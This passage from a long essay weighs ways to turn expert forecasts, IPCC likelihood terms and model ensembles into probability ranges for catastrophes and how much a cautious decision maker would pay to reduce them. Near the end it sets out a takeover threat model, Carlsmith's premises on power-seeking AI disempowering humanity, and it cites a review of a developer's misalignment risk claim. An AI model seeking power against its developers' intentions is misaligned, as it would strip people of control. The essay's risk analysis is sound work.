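The public survey's median probability of extinction by 2100 was 5% when it asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds, a 750,000-fold difference. The odds version also listed examples of rare events, such as being struck by lightning, so the difference could be due to the format, the examples, or both. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement disagreed about which mattered more. One thought that people associate percentages with elections and odds with lotteries. Another suspected that the examples mattered more, and proposed a test in which the percentage version would list very rare events and the odds version only fairly common ones.

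The staff member who expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants reasoned that most experts already had considered views and that superforecasters are fluent in probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be enormous. If using odds lowered the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by a factor of 1,000 and the experts' by 10,000, the medians would be 0.00038% and 0.0003%. The most a maxmin decision maker would pay for the measure would then fall from $30 billion to $3.8 million.

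Experts' answers sometimes depend on how a question is worded. AI Impacts got different answers when it asked when AI could perform all tasks and when it could perform all occupations, which surprised the researchers. A member of the LEAP team replied that the two questions may reasonably mean different things. In late 2025 the same person wrote that LEAP was testing for framing effects and would publish more about them. One simple safeguard is to ask first for an order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which already gives a rough interval, and then let the expert narrow it down.

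The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct a LEAP result because the survey question had not asked for a probability. LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would say at the end of 2030 that each description best matched events. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. Critics objected that a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a far higher than 55% chance of winning the election. By early December 2025, the institute had reworded its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

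An expert who is certain that progress will be borderline, with 23% of the panel calling it rapid, would answer 23%. An expert who sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone calls it rapid, and otherwise expects nobody to, would also answer 23% if reporting the average share they expect. The vote share therefore can't be used to combine LEAP's forecasts of an AI catastrophe under slow and rapid progress.

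### Combining the intervals

Before combining intervals, the analyst has to make sure that the experts meant the same thing by them. The method of combining them then makes a large difference, for example when one expert gives a range of 0.1% to 0.8% and another gives 0.5% to 5%.

| Method | Combined interval | Most a maxmin decision maker would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.1% to 5% | $50 billion |
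| Averaged endpoints | 0.3% to 2.9% | $29 billion |
| Intersection | 0.5% to 0.8% | $8 billion |

If the measure costs $10 billion, a maxmin decision maker buys it with the union or the averages but not with the intersection.

Taking the intersection of the experts' intervals makes sense if each expert has reliably ruled out everything outside their own interval, as with two instruments whose margins of error are known. Otherwise, it can turn disagreement into false precision. Ranges of 1% to 5% and 4.9% to 9% overlap only between 4.9% and 5%, and if they were slightly further apart, they would not overlap at all.

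The union of the experts' intervals is appropriate if at least one interval is sound and nobody knows which. But a single expert who answers "0 to 100%" makes the union vacuous. Under the set-of-weights rule that Crès and colleagues derived, averaging the endpoints corresponds to using one fixed weighting of the experts. Allowing every weighting gives the union, with any gaps between the intervals filled in.

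Kriegler and colleagues compared several pooling rules and found averaging the most robust against outliers, but many of their experts' probabilities were in the tens of per cent. For rare catastrophes, a single outlier can also dominate the average. If nine experts give an upper probability of 1% and a tenth gives 100%, the average is 10.9%, and the most a maxmin decision maker would pay rises from $10 billion to $109 billion. The median stays at 1%. Taking the medians of the lower and upper probabilities therefore seems safer for a small panel, except, as before, when an outlier's published reasons persuade reviewers from more than one group.

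## Can calibrated words be turned into probability intervals?

Experts who hesitate to give lower and upper probabilities may be willing to choose a word, which a published scale can convert into an interval. The best-known scale is from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, define seven main terms and allow three more, marked with an asterisk. The last column applies maxmin to the measure in the running example, which cuts the probability of a $10 trillion loss by a tenth.

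| Term | Probability | Most a maxmin decision maker would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | $1 trillion |
| Extremely likely* | 95–100% | $1 trillion |
| Very likely | 90–100% | $1 trillion |
| Likely | 66–100% | $1 trillion |
| More likely than not* | over 50–100% | $1 trillion |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | $660 billion |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | $330 billion |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | $100 billion |
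| Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% | $50 billion |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | $10 billion |

The direct conversion includes every prior that gives the event a probability within the term's range. This works tolerably for climate trends but badly for rare catastrophes, because "exceptionally unlikely" covers both 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion. Someone whose credence was 1 in a billion would pay at most $1,000 for the measure, but someone following maxmin would use the 1% and pay up to $10 billion. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI is about 200 times their median for natural pathogens, yet both are "exceptionally unlikely". Bewley's rule does no better, because the ranges for all four "unlikely" terms start at zero, so it never justifies spending anything on the events they describe.

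The ranges also overlap. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, finds it unclear whether "likely" is supposed to exclude "virtually certain". The same doubt at the low end of the scale can change a decision. If "very unlikely" is meant to exclude "extremely unlikely", the range is 5% to 10% instead of 0% to 10%, and someone following Bewley's rule would pay up to $50 billion instead of nothing.

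Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy. They prefer authors to give a numerical range or a full probability distribution when there is enough information, so the words are partly a fallback.

### A separate scale for confidence

The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding as very low, low, medium, high or very high. Authors base this rating on whether the evidence is limited, medium or robust and whether agreement is low, medium or high. Stronger evidence or greater agreement generally means more confidence. Many findings include both a likelihood and a confidence rating, such as the statement that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period of the last 1,400 years in the Northern Hemisphere, with medium confidence. A likelihood given alone implies high or very high confidence.

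Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against interpreting confidence as a probability. "Low confidence" in a forecast of catastrophe means that the forecast has weak support, not that the catastrophe is improbable. Even specialists confuse the two. *Climate scientists set the bar of proof too high* (2021) treats "medium confidence" as broadly equivalent to "more likely than not", which would turn a rating of the evidence into a probability range of 50% to 100%.

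A paper on the European Food Safety Authority's approach, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, explains why this kind of conversion fails. Decisions require the range and probability of the possible answers, and ratings of evidence and agreement do not provide these by themselves. More evidence can even lower confidence if it uncovers a problem nobody had considered.

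### Nested sets

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, in *Climate Change Assessments* (2017), propose a way to use both scales in a decision. Each level of confidence gets its own set of priors, and each set lies inside the next:

L₀ ⊂ L₁ ⊂ L₂ ⊂ …

L₀ contains the priors that the experts find most plausible, and each larger set adds some that they find less plausible. The experts can be more confident that a larger set contains the right probabilities, so they can state a wide interval with high confidence or a narrow one with lower confidence.

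Bradley and colleagues combine these sets with Hill's 2013 decision model. The decision maker first measures how much is at stake. A "cautiousness coefficient", which represents the decision maker's attitude to uncertainty, converts the stakes into a required level of confidence. The decision maker then takes the smallest set that reaches this level and applies a rule such as maxmin or alpha-maxmin to it.

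The motive is that ordinary maxmin ignores the scale of a decision. Multiplying every utility by 100,000 multiplies each option's worst expected utility by 100,000, so the ranking stays the same. Bradley and colleagues compare building a nuclear plant near a town with boarding a bus without a ticket. Each has a small chance of a bad outcome, and if the two choices differ only in the scale of their utilities, maxmin over a fixed set of probabilities must treat them alike. Bradley and colleagues think it reasonable to be more cautious about the plant.

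Their proposal also needs only a ranking of confidence levels. Other rules, such as the smooth ambiguity model, require numerical weights, which the IPCC does not provide.

### The climate-sensitivity example

Climate sensitivity is the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The IPCC concluded with high confidence in its fifth assessment report that climate sensitivity is likely between 1.5°C and 4.5°C and extremely unlikely to be below 1°C. It concluded with medium confidence that a value above 6°C is very unlikely.

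These findings seem to clash. If the probability of 1.5–4.5°C is at least 66%, at most 34% remains for all other values, including those above 6°C. High confidence in the first finding therefore implies high confidence that the probability of exceeding 6°C is at most 34%. Yet the IPCC expressed only medium confidence about values above 6°C.

The clash disappears if confidence applies to a statement about probability rather than to a range of temperatures. The experts can then have medium confidence that the probability of exceeding 6°C is at most 10%, and high confidence that it is at most 34%.

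Bradley and colleagues illustrate this with a few invented probability curves. The medium-confidence set has two curves, which give values above 6°C a probability of almost zero and just under 10%, so the interval is 0% to 10%. The high-confidence set adds curves with fatter tails, one of which gives 20%, so the interval widens to 0% to 20%. For values below 1°C, the interval is 0% to 1% with medium confidence and 0% to 5% with high confidence.

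The 20% comes from the invented curves, since the IPCC's published findings imply only the weaker limit of 34%. An analyst who wants a complete set of priors must fill such gaps. Bradley and colleagues found no case where the IPCC had answered the same question at two confidence levels, and they recommend that it do so where the evidence allows.

Even then, separate findings do not determine a set of joint probabilities. If low rainfall and low temperatures each have a probability of at least 66%, the probability of both could be as low as 32%.

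### When the stakes choose the set

Suppose experts put the probability of a catastrophe between 0.1% and 0.8% with medium confidence, and between 0.1% and 5% with high confidence. One measure costs $10 million and cuts the probability of a $10 billion loss by a tenth. Another costs $10 billion and does the same for a $10 trillion loss. Each is worth buying only if the probability exceeds 1%. A decision maker who requires medium confidence for the smaller decision and high confidence for the larger one declines the first measure and buys the second.

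This arrangement separates evidence from taste better than ordinary maxmin does, because scientists supply the nested sets and the public or its representatives decide how much confidence to require. Scientists then have no reason to widen a range just to be safe. Bradley and colleagues suggest asking policymakers at the start of an assessment which confidence levels they need, because authors who report only one level may seem to have chosen it for their readers.

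Human extinction is a hard case for the model, because the stakes seem to require the highest level of confidence, and the set of probabilities at that level may be so wide that it rules out almost nothing. The IPCC reported none of its three conclusions about climate sensitivity with very high confidence, and Bradley and colleagues suggest that the experts' range at that level might look uninformative. Maxmin would then justify the same extreme payments as it does with a vacuous set, and caution would count twice, first in widening the set and then in choosing by its worst case. Bradley and colleagues argue that their approach tempers maxmin, and it does for low-stakes decisions, where the set is narrow.

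The choice of set depends on how the decision maker measures the stakes, which the model leaves open. If the worst possible outcome determines them, even a $1,000 study of extinction requires the widest set. If the amount spent determines them, an agency could divide a $10 billion programme into a thousand small projects and reject each one using the narrow set, although it would have approved the whole programme using the wide one.

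### Whose probabilities are they?

The philosopher Margherita Harris argues in *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* that the IPCC could not apply the proposal coherently. If the curves represented possible objective chances, confidence could be the IPCC authors' credence that the right curve is in a given set. But most of the spread in estimates of climate sensitivity reflects incomplete knowledge, not physical randomness.

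If the curves instead represent credences based on all the evidence, there are two problems. First, scientists have rarely worked out even one such distribution. For climate sensitivity, one of the first ambitious attempts to combine the different lines of evidence appeared only in 2020. Second, nobody has a principled way to rank the distributions that the evidence permits. Bradley and colleagues compared confidence to the weight of the evidence, but Harris replies that if every distribution in the collection is based on the same evidence, the weight is the same for all of them.

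Authors could start from the curves in published studies, but Harris objects that each study typically uses only part of the evidence, so its curve doesn't represent anyone's overall opinion. On this view, authors should instead combine the evidence into one distribution.

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*. They defend trading precision for confidence and blame the opposition on an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the IPCC. They also deny that their proposal depends on sorting curves in any particular way, and add that the IPCC used a version of that procedure in its sixth assessment. The IPCC's use of the procedure shows that it is workable, but not that the resulting ranking is justified.

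Forecasts of extinction avoid the problem with single studies because each forecaster gives an overall credence, but the ranking problem remains. One option is to rank sets by how much of the panel they cover. For extinction from AI, the narrower set could span the 2022 group medians, from 0.38% to 3%, and the wider one the middle 90% of individual forecasts, from about one in a million to 37%. Unlike trimming, this keeps the outlying forecasts available for decisions that demand more confidence. But a forecast's popularity is weak evidence that it is right, and calling the narrower set "medium confidence" and the wider one "high" would be a convention.

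Dethier raises a more basic doubt about whether the IPCC's likelihood terms express ordinary probabilities at all. For human-caused warming up to 2010–2019, the IPCC drew on three studies. A Bayesian study put a 90% probability on a range of 0.89–1.17°C. A study using classical statistics gave 0.92–1.30°C, where 90% describes how often the method would capture the true value in repeated use. A third study gave 0.94–1.22°C. The IPCC took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three, and called this range of 0.8–1.3°C "likely".

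In an earlier assessment, the authors changed "very likely" to "likely" to allow for errors that the statistics missed. Dethier concludes that the terms express only how compatible a hypothesis is with the evidence, according to the best available method. Using these compatibility scores in a decision calculation requires extreme care. Building a set of priors from IPCC terms therefore requires a further judgment that the scores are close enough to reasonable credences.

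### How readers understand the words

The conversion also depends on readers using the official ranges. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a 2014 study by Budescu and three colleagues, which collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 24 countries in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. In every sample, their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC authors had intended.

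According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, although the IPCC uses it to mean at least 90%. Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that the public took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average. In the running example, a decision maker who made the same mistake and used 41% as the upper probability would pay up to $410 billion instead of $100 billion.

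One group in the study had the IPCC's conversion table. Another saw the numerical range next to the word in every sentence, and their answers were more accurate and varied less. For the most extreme terms, showing the numbers doubled the share of answers within the official range. Budescu recommends always printing the numbers, replacing the overlapping ranges with separate ones, and letting authors narrow a range when the data justify it. He also recommends moving the boundaries to match everyday usage. In British and Australian samples, a scale derived from Americans' everyday use of the words matched about 40% of readers' interpretations, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. That would help with ordinary forecasts, but it would make "very unlikely" cover a wider range, and rare catastrophes require a narrower one.

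Two phrases can also convey the same probability but leave different impressions. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 participants. In the second, 481 British residents saw either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". The table shows their responses.

| | "Unlikely" | "There is a small possibility" |
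|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 23.9% | 19.4% |
| Chose a reason why the event would not happen | 97% | 20% |
| Thought the speaker disagreed with other scientists | 48% | 22% |
| Applied the phrase to a sea-level rise outside the models' range | 60% | 11% |

In another experiment, participants also inferred more scientific agreement from a range of 10–33% than from "unlikely". The wording did not measurably change their concern about climate change, so it is uncertain how much it would affect support for precautions. But a panel that calls extinction "unlikely" may lead readers to think that its members disagree more than they do.

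Nested sets could cause a similar misunderstanding. *Climate scientists’ wide prediction intervals may be more likely* (Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues, 2019) reports that people perceive wide intervals as less certain, although they are more likely to contain the truth. Readers might therefore trust a range of 0.1% to 0.8% given with medium confidence more than a range of 0.1% to 5% given with high confidence.

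### What "low" means for AI risk

AI developers also describe catastrophic risks in words. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers did not intend. METR examined the claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

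The word "low" does not by itself justify any particular upper probability. Juanchich and colleagues note that the IPCC accepts "the likelihood is low" as an alternative to "unlikely", which would mean anything up to 33%. Participants in their first experiment took the phrase to mean about 18% on average. A company that calls a risk of catastrophe low presumably means a far smaller probability, but that could be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. For the measure in the running example, a probability of 1 in 100 justifies paying up to $10 billion, and 1 in a million justifies up to $1 million.

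Nested sets are a natural way to express METR's verdict. The most plausible probabilities are low, but a set that deserved high confidence would also include higher ones. For example, a developer could report that the risk is below 0.1% with medium confidence and below 3% with high confidence. A decision maker with a threshold of 1% would then know that the decision depends on how much confidence to require. Neither figure would be an upper bound on the risk through 2100, because METR based its agreement on what the models could do in 2026.

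### Finer steps below 1%

A scale for existential risk could divide the IPCC's lowest category into bands that each span a factor of ten. In this sketch, the bands do not overlap, and each includes its lower end.

| Probability | As odds | Most a maxmin decision maker would pay | Superforecasters' 2022 medians for extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% to 1% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | $10 billion | AI (0.38%) |
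| 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | Nuclear war (0.074%), engineered pathogens (0.01%) |
| 0.001% to 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | Natural pathogens (0.0018%) |
| 0.0001% to 0.001% | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | None |
| Below 0.0001% | Below 1 in a million | $1 million | None |

The bands have no names because readers who misjudge "very unlikely" would struggle to distinguish five synonyms for "tiny". Printing both percentages and odds makes sense because the public's answers about extinction differed greatly between the two formats. Experts who cannot tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 1,000 should choose several adjacent bands.

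Experts could rarely use the lowest bands with high confidence because, as Ord and colleagues pointed out, even a small chance that their reasoning is unsound can push the risk into a higher band.

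## Can a collection of models serve as the set?

An analyst can build the set of priors from several models of the same risk, using the probability distribution that each one yields. Anyone can inspect a model's assumptions and rerun it, whereas an expert who offers a number, a range or a word has usually weighed the evidence in private.

Ilut and Schneider show how this differs from averaging. Suppose climate models give very different probabilities that the sea will rise by more than a foot by 2050, and a Bayesian's weighted average of them is one third. New research then changes every model's probability to one third. The Bayesian would pay the same for insurance as before, but a maxmin decision maker who stood to lose from the rise would pay less, because the highest probability in the set has fallen to one third.

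### Within, across and about models

*Uncertainty and decision-making during a crisis* (Berger, Berger and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three layers of uncertainty. Uncertainty within a model is the risk that remains even if the model is right, as when tossing a fair coin. Uncertainty across models is about which candidate model, or which parameter values, to use. Uncertainty about models is doubt that any of the candidates is adequate. The paper adds that this last layer can be seen as uncertainty about the predictions of models that nobody has developed yet.

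Suppose three models give probabilities of 0.5%, 2% and 4% for a catastrophic pandemic. Each figure reflects the uncertainty within one model, and the range from 0.5% to 4% reflects the uncertainty across them. If all three models leave out the deliberate release of a pathogen, neither the figures nor the range accounts for that omission.

Maxmin over the collection deals only with the first two layers. Ghirri, Marinacci and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-making under model misspecification*, note that the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed an early version of the rule, assumed that the correct model was among the candidates. They apply a rule that drops this assumption. If C is the collection of models, the value of an option f is

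V(f) = min over all P of { E_P[u(f)] + (1/λ) × min over Q in C of R(P‖Q) }.

P can be any distribution, including one that no model produced. R is relative entropy, so the second term penalises P according to its distance from the nearest model. λ measures how much the decision maker fears that all the models are wrong. As λ approaches zero, the penalty excludes every P outside C, and the rule reduces to maxmin over C.

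For a single catastrophe with loss L, the decision maker solves the minimisation by taking the highest probability that any model gives and multiplying its odds by e^(λL). If that factor is 2, a probability of 3% becomes 5.8%. If the loss doubles, the factor becomes 4 and the 3% becomes 11%, so this rule becomes more cautious as the stakes rise, unlike ordinary maxmin. But the models do not determine λ. And as with a relative-entropy ball, a catastrophe to which every model gives zero probability stays at zero.

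### Twenty curves for climate sensitivity

The leading example of a set built from published models concerns climate sensitivity. In *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal (2012) treated 20 published probability distributions of climate sensitivity as rival priors.

*Uncertainty and Decision Making in Climate Change Economics* (Heal and Millner 2014) explains how researchers produce such a curve. They run a climate model many times with different values for its uncertain parameters, and each run gives a figure for climate sensitivity. They then weight the runs. Some studies treat all parameter values as equally likely, some use experts' opinions, and most of the recent ones give more weight to values that reproduce past climate. Studies also use different past data, including ancient climates, the cooling after volcanic eruptions, and twentieth-century thermometer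 readings.

The curves are fairly similar at the low end. They give a very low probability to a sensitivity below 1°C, and most put much of their weight between 2°C and 4.5°C. According to Heal and Millner, much of the disagreement is in the upper tails, because the data do little to rule out high values. The upper tails are the parts of the curves that matter for a catastrophe.

*Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2 °C* (Meinshausen, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2009) works out what the disagreement implies for one event, warming of more than 2°C during this century. Its lead author supplied the curves to Millner and colleagues. The table shows the probability of that event for different totals of carbon dioxide emitted from 2000 to 2049.

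| Emissions (billion tonnes) | Range across 18 distributions | Default distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 886 | 8–37% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 10–42% | 25% |
| 1,158 | 16–51% | 33% |
| 1,437 | 29–70% | 50% |

Meinshausen and colleagues had 19 distributions but left the most extreme one out of these ranges. That is harmless in a table of typical results, but for maxmin it has the same effect as trimming an outlying expert, because the omitted distribution would have set the upper probability.

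Millner and colleagues kept all 20 and gave each a weight of one twentieth. They appealed to the principle of insufficient reason, which recommends equal weights when nothing favours one possibility over another. They needed weights because they used the smooth ambiguity model instead of maxmin. It values an option at

V(f) = w₁φ(E₁[u(f)]) + … + w₂₀φ(E₂₀[u(f)]),

where E₁ to E₂₀ are expectations under the 20 distributions and w₁ to w₂₀ are the weights. The function φ rises ever more slowly, so a model under which the option does badly counts for more than its weight alone would suggest. The stronger the aversion to ambiguity, the more the worst model dominates, until the rule behaves like maxmin.

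They do not simply average the curves, because each curve follows from data once someone accepts the model behind it, while the weights used to average them are largely arbitrary. An average merges the two, so nobody can tell afterwards how much of the result came from the data.

### Pandemics

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked modelling teams to evaluate the same reopening strategies for a mid-sized American county. As they report in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, the projections from 17 models varied widely in magnitude, but the ranking of the strategies was nearly the same across models. In the combined results, up to half the population could catch the virus if every workplace reopened, and workplace restrictions cut the median number of infections by 82%. The project helped lead to the COVID-19 Scenario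 Modeling Hub, which began supplying projections from multiple models to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in December 2020.

If every prior in a set favours one option over another, maxmin never reverses that ranking, however wide the set. But the 17 models agreed on how the options rank by infections, and a government must also consider the harm done by the restrictions. Suppose that after full reopening one model projects infections in 10% of the county and another in 50%, and that restrictions would prevent 82% of them in both. The restrictions then prevent infections in 8% of the population in the first model and 41% in the second. If they do as much harm as infecting 20% of the population, they are worth imposing only in the second model. A government following maxmin would evaluate both options using the second model, and so would impose the restrictions.

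Berger and colleagues apply the three layers to school closures. By the end of April 2020, 191 countries had closed their schools, with little evidence about how much children spread the virus and conflicting results from models. The policymaker chooses whether to close schools and for how long, and each model projects the benefits and costs of each choice. Berger and colleagues think it can be reasonable to keep the models separate instead of averaging them. They also suggest that officials could reach a tentative decision by their usual methods and then check whether any formal decision rule would justify it.

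### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the cooling that could follow if smoke from burning cities blocked sunlight. Research groups have reached very different results for wars of similar size. In 2007, Alan Robock and colleagues simulated a war in which India and Pakistan used 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs. They assumed 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere, and the average surface temperature fell by about 1.25°C. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires as well as the climate. They found most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it, so the cooling would be slight. Robock's group objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a suburb with much less to burn than a dense South Asian city.

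Much of this dispute is about fire, so running ten more climate models on the same 5 million tonnes of soot would not capture it. The simulations also assume a war and trace its effects, so they are not yet priors. An analyst still has to add the probability of the war, the range of possible soot and the deaths from failed harvests. Suppose, for illustration, that the war has a 5% chance and would cause a global catastrophe with a probability of 60% on one group's physics and 1% on the other's. The probability of catastrophe is then 3% or 0.05%. For the measure in the running example, the first figure justifies paying up to $30 billion and the second up to $500 million.

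### AI timelines

The closest counterpart for AI is a timeline model, which forecasts when AI will reach some level of ability. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" model starts with a probability distribution over the amount of computation needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would transform the world economy. It then estimates when a developer could afford that much computation, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and larger budgets.

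The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that replacing some of Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' predictions from the 2022 tournament moves the median date to about 2090. Cotra's own median was 2050 in 2020 and 2040 in 2022. The dates differ mostly because the superforecasters expected the price of computation to fall more slowly and spending to grow more slowly.

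These three dates should not count as three models. All of them are based on the assumption that transformative AI arrives once someone can afford to train it. The tournament had no question about how much computation that would take, so the 2090 figure relies on Cotra's distribution. If that distribution is badly wrong, replacing the other inputs does not correct the error.

The superforecasters' direct answers suggest that they did not trust the model. With their inputs, the model gives transformative AI by 2070 a probability of about 35%, but their median was 3.75% when the institute asked them outright. Part of the gap could come from the survey's definition, which required world output in some year to exceed its previous peak by more than 15%. The same group gave 13% to a looser definition that included AI able to replace human labour cheaply.

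Getting a probability of catastrophe from a timeline also requires an estimate of how dangerous transformative AI would be. Suppose that transformative AI by 2070 would bring a 5% chance of extinction and that there is no risk otherwise. The model's 35% then implies a 1.75% risk of extinction, and the direct answer of 3.75% implies 0.19%. If the $10 billion measure is worth buying only when the risk is above 1%, a decision maker who uses the model buys it, and one who uses the direct answer doesn't. The 5% would have to come from another source, usually a multi-step argument about how AI could take over.

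Newer timeline models rely more on observed progress. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a model of how automated coding could speed up AI research. It draws on METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete. Several other recent forecasts extrapolate the same measurements, so a collection of all these forecasts would contain many distributions that depend on one data series.

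### Neither a floor nor a ceiling

Analysts collect the models that happen to exist, which are not a random sample of the models that scientists could reasonably build. A simple formula shows how little a large collection may add. If N estimates are equally precise and every pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With 20 estimates and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.9. A thousand such estimates would be worth no more than two. For climate sensitivity nobody knows the correlation. Heal and Millner (2015), in *Should climate policy account for ambiguity?*, call it a practical impossibility to disentangle the dependencies, because researchers calibrated the models on related data and made similar assumptions.

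The spread can therefore be much too narrow. Heal and Millner's 2014 paper describes how Marshall Burke and colleagues reran seven studies of the economic effects of climate change, most of which had relied on a single climate model. Using the full range of climate models widened the 95% confidence intervals by up to a factor of five. Even the full range leaves out whatever all the models omit. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface* argues that models both carry uncertainty and shape it through their simplifications and omissions. Early COVID-19 models also shared gaps in their data. *Epidemic responses under uncertainty* notes that scarce testing and symptomless carriers made the disease hard to measure.

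The spread can also be too wide. A collection may include old studies, or studies that used only part of the evidence, and combining their evidence could rule out some of the extreme values. Some of the spread may also come from policy choices rather than uncertainty about the climate. Heal and Millner report that beyond about 50 years, most of the variation in temperature projections comes from different assumptions about future emissions. Emissions depend partly on policy, so a government deciding whether to cut them should compare its options under each climate model. If it put high-emission and low-emission runs into one set, it would be treating its own decision as uncertainty about the climate.

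The share of models that predict an outcome is also not the probability of that outcome. Meinshausen and colleagues also ran every combination of 19 simulated climate models and 10 carbon-cycle models. They warned that the share of these runs that exceeded 2°C does not support any statement about probability.

### Duplicates, past fit and missing mechanisms

The easiest flaw to fix is double counting. An earlier version of the climate paper, Millner, Dietz and Heal's *Ambiguity and climate policy*, lists the 20 curves by study. They come from only 16 studies, four of which supplied two curves each, based on different starting assumptions. Two of those four have the same lead author, Forest, so weighting each curve equally gives that author's work 20% of the total weight, compared with 12.5% if each study were weighted equally.

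Exact copies of a model don't affect a maxmin decision, because repeating a prior leaves the lowest and highest probabilities unchanged. Dropping near-copies changes the decision only if it removes the most extreme prior, and then the analyst needs a reason for keeping a less extreme near-copy instead. Suppose three closely related models give a catastrophe a probability of 1% and a fourth, built separately, gives it 5%. Merging the three into one raises the average from 2% to 3%, but the upper probability stays at 5%.

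A second remedy weights models by how well they reproduce the past. This works for election polls. Heal and Millner's 2015 paper cites FiveThirtyEight, which used the records of many roughly independent polls to combine them into a forecast more accurate than any single poll. Outbreak models can also build a record, because each wave tests them within months. The combined six-month projections that Shea and colleagues collected were close to what later happened in similar counties.

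A model's fit to past data is much weaker evidence of how well it predicts an unprecedented event. Suppose two models reproduce the history of AI equally well, but in one of them progress accelerates sharply once AI can do most AI research. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds between the models by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the data. That ratio is one until AI can do most AI research, so the models keep the weights the analyst first gave them, even if they imply risks of 0.5% and 5%.

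Millner and colleagues also point out that climate scientists had already used the historical record to produce the curves, so they could not use it again to judge which curve was best. Heal and Millner remark that a real test would require an exact copy of the Earth, exposed to more carbon dioxide. They have more confidence in the physics behind climate models, which has succeeded in countless other applications, than in models of economic growth and technical change. AI timeline models resemble those models of growth and technical change. By the time the institute published its summary, Cotra's and the superforecasters' forecasts of the price of computation had both proved wrong, though Cotra's was closer. That favours Cotra's price forecast, but it is not evidence that enough computation will produce transformative AI.

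Neither remedy adds a mechanism that every model lacks, so a third remedy is to ask experts how far to widen the range. Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, cautions against presenting raw model output as a direct projection when policy depends on it. The IPCC authors made this kind of correction when they changed "very likely" to "likely". Such a correction can greatly increase the worst-case probability. A model's 90% interval might leave a 5% probability on each side. If experts will say only that the true value has at least a 66% chance of lying inside that interval, the probability of a value above it could be as high as 34%.

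Besides widening the range of probabilities, experts can name what a model leaves out, such as deliberate release in a pandemic model or denser cities in a fire simulation. Modellers can then add it, and others can check the result. Mechanisms nobody has thought of still need a separate allowance, such as epsilon-contamination.

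## What happens to the range when a catastrophe is broken into steps?

A multi-step argument can estimate the chance that advanced AI would end in catastrophe, which a timeline model leaves out. If the analyst gives each step a range of probabilities, multiplying the lower ends gives the bottom of the overall range, and multiplying the upper ends gives the top. This range can be far wider than the spread of the experts' own totals, because it can combine answers that no expert would give together.

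### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known argument of this kind concerns AI systems that seek power over people because power would help them pursue goals their developers did not intend. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) divides the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. The table gives his probability for each premise and the median from superforecasters who assessed the same premises for the company Good Judgment, as reported in Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

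| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, makes plans, and understands what power would let it do | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
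| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | 5.1% | 0.2% |

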